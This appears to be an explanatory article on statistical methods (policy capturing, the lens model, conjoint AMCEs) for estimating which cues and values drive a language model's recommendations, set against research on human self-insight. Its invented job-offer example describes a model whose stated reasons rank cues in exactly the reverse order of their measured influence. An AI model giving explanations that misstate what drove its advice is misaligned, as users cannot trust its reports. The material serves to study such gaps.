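# Measuring which values drive a language model's recommendations

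## How cue weights are estimated from decisions

Judgment analysis is a family of statistical methods for working out how much each piece of information counted in someone's decisions. An analyst collects many decisions by one judge, records what the judge knew in each case, and looks for how the decisions varied with that information. Psychologists developed the methods in the 1950s and 1960s in studies of clinicians and military personnel officers. Researchers now also apply them to large language models, since people ask these models what to buy, where to stay and which job to take.

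Suppose a user describes two job offers and asks a model which one to accept. The model recommends the second and explains that its shorter hours would leave more time for the user's family. The second job also pays $30,000 more. To find out whether the model would give the same advice if the pay were equal, or if the hours were equal and the pay still differed, a researcher can change those facts and ask again. The model's explanation is not enough to tell, and its single recommendation is consistent with many different ways of weighing hours against money. By varying the facts systematically, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the recommendation.

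A *cue* is a piece of information in a case that may affect the decision. Pay, working hours and the employer's record are cues in the job case. A *level* is a setting of a cue in an experiment, such as a salary of $60,000 or $90,000. A *value* is a consideration that someone treats as worth promoting or protecting, such as honesty, thrift or family life. Experimenters can't insert values into a case as they can cues, so inferring a value from a cue's weight requires a separate argument. For example, high pay might stand for security, status or the means to raise children.

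The *estimated weight* of a cue is how strongly it affects a judge's decisions, as inferred from many of them. A *reported weight* is the importance the judge gives a cue when asked for a rating or a percentage. A *mention rate* is the share of the judge's explanations that name the cue as a reason. For instance, in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models choose one hotel out of five and justify the choice in a sentence or two, then used a keyword dictionary to count which hotel features came up in 35,223 of these justifications. The *stated-estimated gap* is the mismatch between estimated weights and either reported weights or mention rates. Psychologists use *self-insight* to mean how closely people's reported weights match their estimated ones. AI researchers more often speak of *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation, or the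 *chain of thought* a model writes before its answer, reflects what produced the answer.

### Policy capturing

The basic technique is to regress a judge's decisions on the cues the judge saw, which is called *policy capturing*. "Policy" means a person's settled way of turning information into a judgment. The name goes back to a US Air Force personnel laboratory at Lackland, according to recollections in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). Researchers there could compute the best assignment of people to jobs if they had the value of each person in each job, but nobody could supply those values. Air Force counsellors made such placements all the time, so the researchers proposed to fit a regression to the counsellors' judgments and use its predictions as the missing values.

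A study of British bail decisions shows the usual steps. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe it in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Dhami and Ayton chose nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties, after reading legal guidelines, interviewing judges and watching hearings. They then posted 41 hypothetical cases to 81 judges, who chose unconditional bail, bail with conditions or custody for each one. Seven cases were duplicates, included to check whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice, and the researchers kept another seven aside to test the fitted model. The judges ranked the cues by importance only after they had decided the cases.

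People may judge a hypothetical case on paper differently from a real one in person. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reports a test of this in which rheumatologists scored patients in the clinic and, some weeks later, scored the same observations on paper. In a typical result, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.9. This is less of a concern for a language model in one respect, since it ordinarily receives cases as text.

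The traditional analysis fits a separate equation to each judge:

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Y is the judgment, such as a rating from 0 to 100. Each X is the level of one cue in the case, b₀ is a constant, and e is the residual, the part of the judgment that the weighted sum doesn't account for. The regression finds the b's that minimize the sum of squared residuals over all the cases.

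A coefficient such as b₁ is the expected change in the judgment when its cue goes up by one unit and the other cues stay the same. If X₁ is pay in thousands of dollars and b₁ is 0.8, an extra $10,000 adds 8 points to the rating. For a cue with two levels, coded 0 and 1, the coefficient is the expected difference in the judgment between those levels. When the decision is yes or no, the analyst can code it as 1 or 0 and read the coefficient as a change in the probability of a yes.

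Researchers disagree about which number best expresses a cue's importance. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* favours the raw coefficient because it does not shift when the correlations among the cues change. But the raw coefficient depends on the unit, so a weight per dollar cannot be compared directly with a weight per hour of free time. Kirwan and colleagues lean towards another index, the fall in R² (the share of the variation in judgments that the equation accounts for) when the analyst drops a cue. They think standardized coefficients, which put every cue on a common scale, may work equally well when the cues are nearly uncorrelated. If every well-paid job in the sample also has long hours, no index can reliably separate the effects of pay and hours. An experimenter who writes the cases can avoid this problem by making the cues vary independently.

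The residual deserves as much attention as the weights. Some of it is inconsistency, as when a judge gives two answers to one case. It can also reflect patterns the equation misses. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) points to cues the analyst left out and cues the judge used nonlinearly, for example by caring about salary up to a comfortable income and hardly at all beyond it. Repeating cases helps separate inconsistency from these missed patterns. Baig and colleagues gave eleven of their models 108 hotel choices five times each, with some randomness in the models' output. Eight picked the same hotel every time, while three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3 mini and Qwen 2.5 3B, sometimes changed their choice. For a model as consistent as those eight, a large residual would point to a missing cue or a wrong equation.

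The weights in a well-fitting equation predict how decisions change with the facts, but they do not describe a calculation inside the judge, whether human or artificial. Kirwan and colleagues call such equations descriptive in a mathematical rather than a psychological sense. Dhami and Mumpower note that researchers have reproduced human judgment policies with quite different rules, some of which use a single cue.

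### The lens model, and advice with no right answer

Policy capturing covers half of the lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, explains it through weather forecasting. Tomorrow's temperature is the *criterion*, which the forecaster wants to know but cannot observe. Today's temperature and rainfall are cues, each an imperfect sign of the criterion. The forecaster sees the criterion only through these cues, as if through a lens. A regression on one side of the lens relates the cues to the actual temperature, and a separate regression on the other side relates them to the forecaster's judgment.

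Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the scheme to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from an inkblot test, and the median correlation between their estimates and the patients' actual IQ scores was 0.47. The best linear combination of four inkblot cues correlated with IQ at only 0.48, so the clinicians' limited accuracy seems to have come mostly from the cues and not from how they used them.

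The *lens model equation* makes this kind of diagnosis exact:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is accuracy, the correlation between judgment and criterion. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the criterion, and Rₛ how well they predict the judgments. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it is high when the judge's cue weights are similar to those that best predict the criterion. C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. When C is zero, accuracy is the product of G, Rₑ and Rₛ.

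For the job offers, a researcher can verify which job pays more but cannot measure how much an evening with one's children ought to count against $30,000. A follow-up survey of the user's satisfaction would not solve this, because choosing satisfaction as the criterion is already a judgment about what matters. Without a criterion, rₐ, Rₑ, G and C are undefined, and the researcher can estimate only the judge's weights and Rₛ.

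Psychologists call this the *single-system design*, and Dhami and Mumpower report that it is the most widely used form of the lens model. In an early case they describe, clinicians predicted patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia. No objective outcome was available, so Hammond compared the regression models of two clinicians, a medic and a psychologist. An analyst of a language model's advice is in much the same position. The analyst cannot tell from the weights alone whether the model puts too much weight on pay, but can compare them with another model's weights, with what the user asked for, or with the reasons the model gives.

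Some specialists would not call such work "judgment analysis". In 1998 remarks reprinted by the Brunswik Society, Thomas Stewart and Ray Cooksey reserve that term for studies that model both sides of the lens model and use realistic tasks, and call the one-sided version "policy capturing". They concede that many researchers use the terms loosely, and the broad sense of "judgment analysis" remains common.

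### Conjoint experiments and the AMCE

A *conjoint experiment* varies several cues at once, usually at random, and has the decision-maker rate the resulting *profiles* or choose between them. A profile is one complete option, such as one job offer or one hotel. Market researchers have used the design since the early 1970s to study what consumers want. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) gave it a stronger basis for measuring cause and effect, and studies of language models have used the paper's central quantity.

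Ordinary experiments often change many things together. In one earlier study of attitudes to immigration, researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin to test the effect of ethnicity. Any difference in response could also have come from what readers inferred about the immigrant's education, language or religion. Varying one feature at a time avoids this problem but requires a separate experiment for each feature, and people may answer differently when their attention is on a single feature.

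Varying everything at once produces a very large number of combinations. Hainmueller and colleagues described imaginary presidential candidates by eight attributes, six with six levels and two with two. That makes 186,624 possible candidates, but 311 respondents evaluated only 1,733 pairs. Almost no candidate could appear twice, so comparing whole candidates was impractical. They instead averaged over everything except the attribute of interest.

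The result is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE: the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one cue moves from one level to another. To find the AMCE of a candidate's wealth, imagine a rich candidate with particular other traits facing a particular opponent, and note the probability that voters choose the rich candidate. Make the candidate poor, leave everything else alone, and take the difference between the two probabilities. Do the same for every other combination of traits and opponents, then average the differences, giving each combination the weight it has in the experiment. In symbols:

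AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σ [ E(Y(t₁, a, b)) − E(Y(t₀, a, b)) ] × p(a, b)

Y is 1 if the decision-maker chooses the profile and 0 otherwise. The two levels being compared are t₁ and t₀, the profile's other attributes are a, and the competing profiles' attributes are b. The expectation E averages over respondents, or over repeated runs for a single model. The sum runs over all combinations of a and b, and p(a, b) is the frequency of each combination. For ratings, Y is the rating itself and the formula stays the same.

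Nobody can carry out this calculation directly, because nobody sees one respondent face the same choice with a rich and a poor version of one candidate at the same moment. Random assignment makes that unnecessary. If a coin toss decides which profiles get high pay, the high-pay and low-pay profiles have the same mix of everything else on average, and a plain subtraction gives an unbiased estimate of the AMCE:

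estimated AMCE = (average Y among profiles with t₁) − (average Y among profiles with t₀)

Regressing Y on indicators for the levels gives the same figure, so conjoint analysis is in practice policy capturing on cases whose cues are uncorrelated by design. The estimate also requires no theory of how the decision-maker decides. AMCEs exist whether a judge adds up points, looks at the most important cue first or takes the first acceptable option. This is convenient for studying language models, because how they decide is largely unknown.

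The guarantee assumes that earlier tasks don't influence later ones and that the order of the profiles doesn't matter. The order assumption is doubtful for language models, so Baig and colleagues shuffled the hotels and treated list position as another cue. Some combinations of attributes also make no sense, such as a research scientist with no formal education. An experimenter who excludes such combinations has to estimate the effect of occupation separately at each level of education and then average the results.

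The AMCE is also only an average, and a cue might count heavily in some cases and not at all in others. To measure this variation, Hainmueller and colleagues define the *interaction effect*, which is the difference between a cue's AMCE at one level of a second cue and its AMCE at another. When interactions are strong, there may be no single answer to how much one cue matters. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about the lens model.

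To compare cues, analysts often convert the effects into *importance shares*. A cue's share is its range, the difference in effect between its least and most favourable levels, divided by the sum of the ranges for all cues. In the hotel experiment, published in June 2026, raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the probability of a recommendation by 31.65 percentage points, averaged over the twelve models. Raising the price from $129 to $249 a night lowered it by 30.03 points. An eco-certificate increased it by 11.61 points and a large number of reviews by 8.31, and four weaker cues had ranges of 3.68, 1.79, 1.55 and 0.11. The ranges add up to 88.73, so guest rating has a share of 31.65 / 88.73, or 35.7%, and price has a share of 33.8%.

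Shares are simple to read but easy to misinterpret. They drop the sign of each effect, so a feature that lowers the model's chance of choosing an option looks the same as one that raises it. They also depend on the levels tested. At $189 the price effect was 21.36 points, so an experiment that stopped at that price would have given price a share of about 27%, if the other effects had stayed the same, even though the models had not changed.

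### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher has a language model rate job offers from 0 to 100. Each offer has three cues with two levels each, which makes eight profiles: pay (high or low), time for family (high or low) and the employer's ethics (good or bad). The model rates each profile 25 times, with a short explanation each time, and its average ratings are as follows.

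| Pay | Family time | Employer's ethics | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Good | 85 |
| High | High | Bad | 65 |
| High | Low | Good | 75 |
| High | Low | Bad | 55 |
| Low | High | Good | 45 |
| Low | High | Bad | 25 |
| Low | Low | Good | 35 |
| Low | Low | Bad | 15 |

The four high-pay offers average (85 + 65 + 75 + 55) / 4 = 70, and the four low-pay offers average (45 + 25 + 35 + 15) / 4 = 30. The effect of pay is therefore 40 points. The same subtraction gives 55 − 45 = 10 points for family time and 60 − 40 = 20 points for ethics. A regression on these ratings, with the better level of each cue coded 1 and the worse level 0, returns

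rating = 15 + 40 × pay + 10 × family time + 20 × ethics

and it reproduces all eight averages exactly, so the residuals are zero. Nothing real is this clean. The exact fit also rules out interactions, which the average effects alone would not do: a model that gave 80 points for high pay at ethical employers and nothing for it at unethical ones would have the same average effect of 40.

The three ranges add up to 70. The importance shares are 40/70 = 57% for pay, 10/70 = 14% for family time and 20/70 = 29% for ethics.

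Suppose the model now chooses between offers instead of rating them. The researcher draws two offers at random from the eight, and the model takes the one it rates higher, with a coin toss if the two are identical. A high-pay offer then wins 75% of the time and a low-pay offer 25%, so pay has an AMCE of 50 percentage points. Family time has an AMCE of 12.5 points and ethics one of 25. The shares are again 57%, 14% and 29%, but only because the invented ratings are evenly spaced, 10 points apart. If every offer in the experiment has high pay, the AMCE of ethics doubles to 50 points and that of family time to 25, even though the model's ratings have not changed. This happens because pay, which decided half of the pairs before, now decides none. For this reason, Hainmueller and colleagues insist that researchers state which mix of profiles their averages refer to.

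However, pay appears as a reason in 50 of the 200 explanations, family time in 190 and the employer's ethics in 120.

| Cue | Effect on rating | Importance share | Mention rate | Rank by share | Rank by mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 40 points | 57% | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| Employer's ethics | 20 points | 29% | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Family time | 10 points | 14% | 95% | 3 | 1 |

The percentages in the two columns are on different scales. Shares add up to 100%, while mention rates here add up to 180% because one explanation can name several cues. Subtracting 25% from 57% would therefore mean little. It is safer to compare the rankings, which are exactly reversed. With only three cues, a random ordering would produce a perfect reversal one time in six, which is a reason to use more cues in a real experiment.

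The model gives 55 points to a well-paid job with little family time at an unethical employer and 45 to a badly paid job with plenty of family time at an ethical employer, even though someone who read the explanations would expect family time to be the deciding factor.

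## How well people report their own weights

Psychologists have compared people's reported weights with their estimated weights since the 1960s, and their results are the obvious baseline for language models. People usually know something about how they weigh cues, but estimates of how much they know depend heavily on how researchers measure both sets of weights.

### The early studies

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending buying. Each company had 11 two-level cues, such as good or poor near-term prospects. Broker A had picked the cues as the smallest set on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. After rating the companies, each broker divided 100 points among the cues according to how much each cue had counted.

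Broker A's points came very close to his estimated weights, and Broker B's were less accurate. But five of the 11 cues had no significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings, although he had given an elaborate reason for including each one. He had also recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

How well the brokers' reports matched their weights also depended on how importance was measured. Good near-term prospects raised Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points and a good past year raised it by 0.43, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Slovic also calculated each cue's share of the variance in the ratings, which grows with the square of the effect. On that index the ratio was about 26 to 1, and neither broker's self-reported points matched the weights well. Slovic preferred the first index for this reason, assuming that experts have some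 insight into their own weighting. That may be right, but an analyst who picks the index that best agrees with people's reports can't then use the agreement as evidence of self-insight.

Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman made a later comparison in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), but cautioned that it was a methodological illustration because its sample and cases were limited. In a 1971 review, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported that judges repeatedly overestimated the weight they gave to minor cues and underestimated their reliance on a few major ones. An index based on squared effects would produce some of this pattern by itself, because squaring increases the major cues' share of the measured weight and reduces the minor cues' share.

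Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further in 1977 and argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with general theories about what makes someone like a thing. These explanations are accurate when the theory happens to match the real influence, but not when that influence isn't obvious.

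However, the shoppers had no reason to suspect that the position of a pair of stockings mattered, whereas the brokers saw a company's price-earnings ratio labelled on the page as one of 11 things to consider. People could completely miss an influence like position and still be good at ranking the cues they know they are using.

### Problems with the measures

Critics replied that people's apparent lack of self-knowledge came partly from how researchers asked. A judge might know their own habits of judgment but be bad at turning them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty, whose work on this includes *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), therefore showed judges sets of estimated weights and asked them to recognize their own. Judges often could, which is evidence of some self-knowledge that numerical reports had missed. But recognition is also an easier test, because a judge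 who remembers only that one cue dominated may be able to pick out the right set if the other judges relied on different cues.

The estimated weights had problems as well. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) points out that the classic studies often required more than 100 judgments, which may have tired people and pushed them towards simpler strategies than they would normally use. The studies' simple regressions could also miss nonlinear preferences, such as a buyer's wish for a house that is neither too small nor too large.

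### The Knowledge of Weights paradigm

Cash and Oppenheimer designed a procedure called the Knowledge of Weights paradigm to avoid these problems. In its first version, participants imagined buying a house. They made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical homes described by six cues: commute time, size, mortgage cost as a share of income, school quality, attractiveness and lot size. Each cue had five levels, which the researchers combined at random.

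Fourteen choices are too few to fit a separate regression to each person, so the researchers used *hierarchical Bayesian estimation*, which also draws on the rest of the sample. If a person's choices are uninformative, their estimates end up close to the sample average. The procedure starts by setting the value of every level of every cue to zero for each person. In each round, it proposes new values and tends to keep those that make the participants' actual choices more likely. After 10,000 rounds of calibration, the researchers averaged the values from another 10,000 rounds. A cue's estimated weight is its importance share, calculated from these averaged values.

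Participants then reported their weights in two ways, in random order. They rated each cue's importance from 1 to 9, and they gave the percentage of their decision that had depended on each of the six cues, totaling 100. They were instructed to think back to the choices they had just made, not to say how important the cues seemed now.

Cash and Oppenheimer compared the two sets of weights by correlating them across people, one cue at a time, and averaging the six correlations. A high correlation for commute time means that people who gave commuting more weight than others also reported giving it more weight. Percentages that must sum to 100 can produce spurious correlations, because raising one lowers the rest. The researchers therefore took the logarithm of each weight and subtracted the person's average logarithm before computing the correlations.

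In the first study, 239 people completed the task twice, 24 to 48 hours apart. The average correlation between estimated weights and reported percentages was 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the second. With the 1-to-9 ratings, it was 0.50 and 0.52. So people reported their weights much better than chance, but practice didn't help them.

Reported weights look better when judged by how well they predict choices. They predicted 81.5% of the second day's choices, almost as many as the 83.6% predicted by weights estimated from the first day's choices. The gap was wider for the first day's choices, at 82% against 93%, but the researchers had fitted the estimated weights to those choices.

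The reports were also more stable than the estimated weights. Between the two days, reported percentages correlated at 0.76 and importance ratings at 0.78, but estimated weights correlated at 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated what the second day's weights would have been if everyone had chosen strictly by their first-day preferences. This raised the correlation to 0.75, so much of the instability seems to have come from people applying their preferences inconsistently. Reported and estimated weights can therefore correlate poorly even when people describe their usual priorities well, because they may not follow those priorities closely on a given day.

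The second study randomly assigned 825 people to choose among jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges. The average correlation between reported percentages and estimated weights was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all four domains. In the third study, 220 people chose among pop songs described by cues such as tempo and decade of release, and the correlation was 0.39. They then listened to three real songs that matched one of their choices. Among those who had not chosen the song they enjoyed most, a larger mismatch between reported and estimated weights was weakly associated with giving up more enjoyment (r = 0.22). Across the studies, participants rated the accuracy of their percentages at about 80 out of 100 on average.

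### Why perfect self-knowledge would not give a correlation of 1

Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would score below 1 in this procedure, so a correlation of about 0.5 should not be judged against 1. Cash and Oppenheimer's 2022 poster, *Do aggregate school ratings improve metacognitive knowledge of cue weights*, used 0.79 as the benchmark for optimal self-knowledge. Their 2024 study, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, in which people chose among hypothetical high schools, gives the same figure and its derivation.

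The researchers created 191 simulated respondents, each of which used a human participant's reported percentages as its actual weights. The simulated respondent multiplied each weight by the school's level on that cue, from 1 to 5, added up the results and always chose the school with the highest total. The researchers then estimated its weights from its 14 choices, as they had for the humans. Although the reported weights were correct by construction, they correlated with the estimated ones at only 0.79 on average, and between 0.64 and 0.90 for individual cues.

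The missing 0.21 comes from the estimation. Many different sets of weights would lead to the same 14 choices, and the hierarchical method resolves the uncertainty by pulling each person's estimated weights towards the sample average. This makes extreme weights look more moderate. In the three Knowledge of Weights studies, no estimated weight exceeded 70.18%, although about 8% of participants reported a weight above 70% for some cue. Importance shares add further distortion because a range can't be negative, so random error gives some weight even to a cue that the person ignored.

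The ceiling also changes with the cues, the sample and the scale, as these average correlations from the two 2024 papers show.

| Decisions | Cues | Scale of weights | People | Simulated perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, general sample | 7 | Percentages | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Schools, parents of high-school-aged children | 7 | Percentages | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Schools, some non-academic cues | 7 | Percentages | 0.48 | 0.79 |
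| Schools, with and without an overall grade | 7 or 8 | Percentages | 0.45–0.50 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Jobs, homes, partners and colleges | 6 | Log-transformed | 0.48–0.51 | 0.59–0.65 |

In the school studies, people fell well short of the ceiling, and parents with a child of the right age did no better than anyone else. In the four-domain study, the shortfall was much smaller and statistically significant only for homes. The gap there was clearer on another measure. Reported and estimated weights implied different choices in 14% to 17% of human tasks, compared with 6% to 7% of simulated ones.

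Even this ceiling is probably too high for a fair test of self-knowledge. The simulated respondents never made a careless choice or changed their minds, but the first study found that people do. So a person who knew their weights perfectly but applied them slightly inconsistently would score below 0.79.

### Modelling how people choose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), found much better self-insight. They objected that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighs all the cues and adds them up, when many people take shortcuts. A regression based on the wrong strategy can misestimate a person's weights and so make an accurate report look mistaken.

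Participants in the studies each made 100 choices between two options, with nine cues for each option. The options were hypothetical homes to rent in two studies and real films in a third, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the standard weighted sum, and the others used one or more of three shortcuts: deciding by a single cue, weighting every relevant cue equally, and considering only which option is better on a cue, not by how much. The weighted sum was the best-fitting model for only 40% of participants. Participants also reported their weights and whether they had used each shortcut.

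Morris and colleagues correlated each participant's reported weights for the nine cues with the estimated weights. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single cue, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those participants excluded. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their exact combination of shortcuts, compared with a chance rate of one in six.

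These figures aren't directly comparable with Cash and Oppenheimer's. If everyone gives the mortgage the most weight and lot size the least, and says so, each person's correlation across cues will be high, even if the reports are useless for telling which buyers care more about the mortgage than others do. Someone testing a single language model has only one respondent, so the appropriate human comparison is the correlation across cues. The longer task also gave more precise estimates. When Morris and colleagues simulated decision-makers with known weights, their method recovered those weights almost perfectly, so their ceiling was much closer to 1.

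People might report their weights accurately just by inferring them from their own choices, as a stranger could. To test this, the researchers showed each of several hundred observers all the choices of one earlier participant and paid them according to how accurately they reported that person's weights and shortcuts. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Greater motivation probably doesn't explain the participants' advantage, since they had no bonus for accuracy. They evidently had some information that the observers lacked. This may have been direct awareness of how they were choosing, but memories of past decisions or beliefs about their own tastes could also have helped.

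The correlations were higher than most specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The task favoured self-insight in some respects. It laid out the cues in a table, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Both features make an influence easier to notice than the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. The results show that people can report the weights of explicit cues far better than the older literature suggested, but they don't refute Nisbett and Wilson's claims about hidden influences.

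### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

When people judge ordinary text, nobody labels the cues for them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) studied this situation using PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models. Before chatting, 1,396 participants rated how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The data are from late 2023, so newer models have replaced those in the study, but this section is about the people who rated them.

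When Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, length was the strongest predictor of a high rating, although the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers also built a text measure for each of seven qualities in the survey. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not favor responses that scored high on its measure any more than other people did.

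The text measures were crude, so the weak link between people's stated priorities and their ratings may not reflect poor self-insight. The measure for factual and informative responses counted numbers and capitalized words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual and informative people found the responses. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, raising a quality's priority by one standard deviation increased its weight by 0.93 rating points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.08 with the text measures. People who cared more about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. These impressions describe a model in general and are averaged over many raters, so some of the larger effect may come from more reliable measurement.

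Participants' specific requests better predicted how much weight they gave individual cues. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this difference.

The data can't establish how well any one participant knew their own weights. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length and several other features, but the typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average.

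## Designing a cue-weight experiment for a language model

A language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or remembering the earlier ones, so experimenters can use designs that would be impractical with people. They still have to decide on the cues, questions, cases and statistics, and each decision affects the weights they find and how fairly they can compare those weights with the model's own account of them.

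### Turning values into cues

The cues should represent considerations that can conflict. If the better-paid job also has shorter hours and a more honest employer, the recommendation doesn't show how the model trades these off. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each with four attributes set to low, medium or high. They kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute. Every choice is then a trade-off, but an option that is strong on one attribute tends to be weaker on the others. Comparing averages would mix up the attributes' effects, so the analyst needs a regression to separate them. Including pairs in which one option is at least as good on every attribute allows the simpler comparison and shows whether the model responds to the cues at all, but some choices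 will then be uninformative about trade-offs.

The levels of a cue should differ in one thing only. "The company makes software for hospitals" and "the company makes software for casinos" differ in social benefit, but also in industry, prestige and perhaps job security. The levels should also match in length and detail. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two hotel rooms and calculated how much each feature was worth to them in Hong Kong dollars. For Llama 3.3 70B, access to the hotel club was worth HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned the breakfast and evening cocktails that came with it, and HK$864 when it mentioned only the access. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the breakfast and cocktails have value themselves. But adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description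 of the harbour view almost doubled the view's value for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama. If an experimenter describes one value more vividly or at greater length than another, the results may reflect the descriptions rather than the values.

Even a well-written cue can stand for several values, as high pay does. To reduce this ambiguity, researchers can give an important value two different cues, such as shorter hours and a shorter commute for family time. If both cues have large effects, the value becomes a more plausible explanation, although the cues might still share some other meaning. The extra cues also make each case longer and less like what a user would write.

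It also helps to include a cue that the model should ignore, to show how much apparent weight the method produces when there should be none. In two versions of the drug task, Freedman and Toni replaced the drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border. The models named these as the most important attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of choices, and the fitted regression picked them out in 1.1% to 1.6%.

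Researchers can also start from existing texts. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and had experts record which factors each story contained, such as whether a harm was avoidable. They then computed AMCEs from models' judgments. The stories are richer than a list of attributes, but nobody assigned the factors to them at random, so a factor's apparent effect may come from something else in the stories that contain it.

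### Rating, choosing, abstaining or giving advice

A rating task shows the model one case at a time and asks for a number. This gives more information per call than a choice does, and no option can benefit from being listed first. However, models may use only part of the scale. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how likely a freelancer was to be hired for a project on a 10-point scale. The scores ran from 3 to 9 and clustered around 6.5. They also warn that the wording may have led the model to consider whether the freelancer would accept the project, which is different from whether the freelancer suits it.

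A forced choice is closer to what a user asks when deciding between two jobs, but it hides the strength of the preference. A model that slightly favours one job may recommend it as consistently as a model that strongly favours it. The two formats can therefore give different weights. Treger (2025) notes in *Changing the lens* that many conjoint studies in political science use or report only the forced choice.

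Real advisers can also recommend neither option or ask for more information. *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* shows that allowing abstention can change the size of an AMCE and even its sign. Suppose a model would never recommend a dishonest employer if it could decline, and half of all offers come from dishonest employers. In a forced choice, honest employers win 75% of the time and dishonest ones 25%, because two dishonest employers sometimes face each other and one has to win. The AMCE is 50 percentage points. If the model can answer "neither", dishonest employers never win and honest ones still win 75% of the time, so the AMCE rises to 75 points. An abstention option also lets the researcher estimate which cues make the model decline. But if the model declines often, few choices are left for estimating everything else.

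Free-text advice is the most realistic format but the hardest to analyse. Someone has to decide which job an answer like "the first job has a lot going for it, but think about the hours" recommends, and coding errors weaken the estimated effects. A sensible compromise is to collect most of the data in a fixed format, then ask for free-text answers on a sample of the same cases to check whether the main weights are similar.

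### Choosing the cases

A *full factorial* design uses every combination of levels. Hoffmann and colleagues created 10,800 freelancer profiles and matched each one with 16 project descriptions, which gave 172,800 cases. This let them estimate any interaction between the cues, such as whether experience counts for more in some projects than in others. The model scored each case three times, for a total of 518,400 calls.

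A *fractional* design uses a carefully chosen subset. In the invented job example from the first section, four of the eight offers would have been enough:

| Pay | Family time | Employer's ethics | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Good | 85 |
| High | Low | Bad | 55 |
| Low | High | Bad | 25 |
| Low | Low | Good | 35 |

These four give the same effects as all eight did: 40 points for pay, 10 for family time and 20 for ethics. But in this subset, the employer is good exactly when pay and family time are both high or both low. If the model gave a bonus for high pay combined with plenty of family time, the analyst would mistake part of it for an effect of ethics. Testing only a fraction of the combinations saves calls, but the analyst has to assume that some interactions are absent.

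*Random* profiles do not require a particular assumption of this kind. Each case combines the levels at random, and the experimenter can stop whenever the estimates are precise enough. The sample will contain few examples of rare combinations. Most studies also draw every level with equal probability, so an average effect may depend heavily on jobs that hardly exist, such as a very well-paid one with a short working week. Reweighting the results to match realistic frequencies is worthwhile where those frequencies are known.

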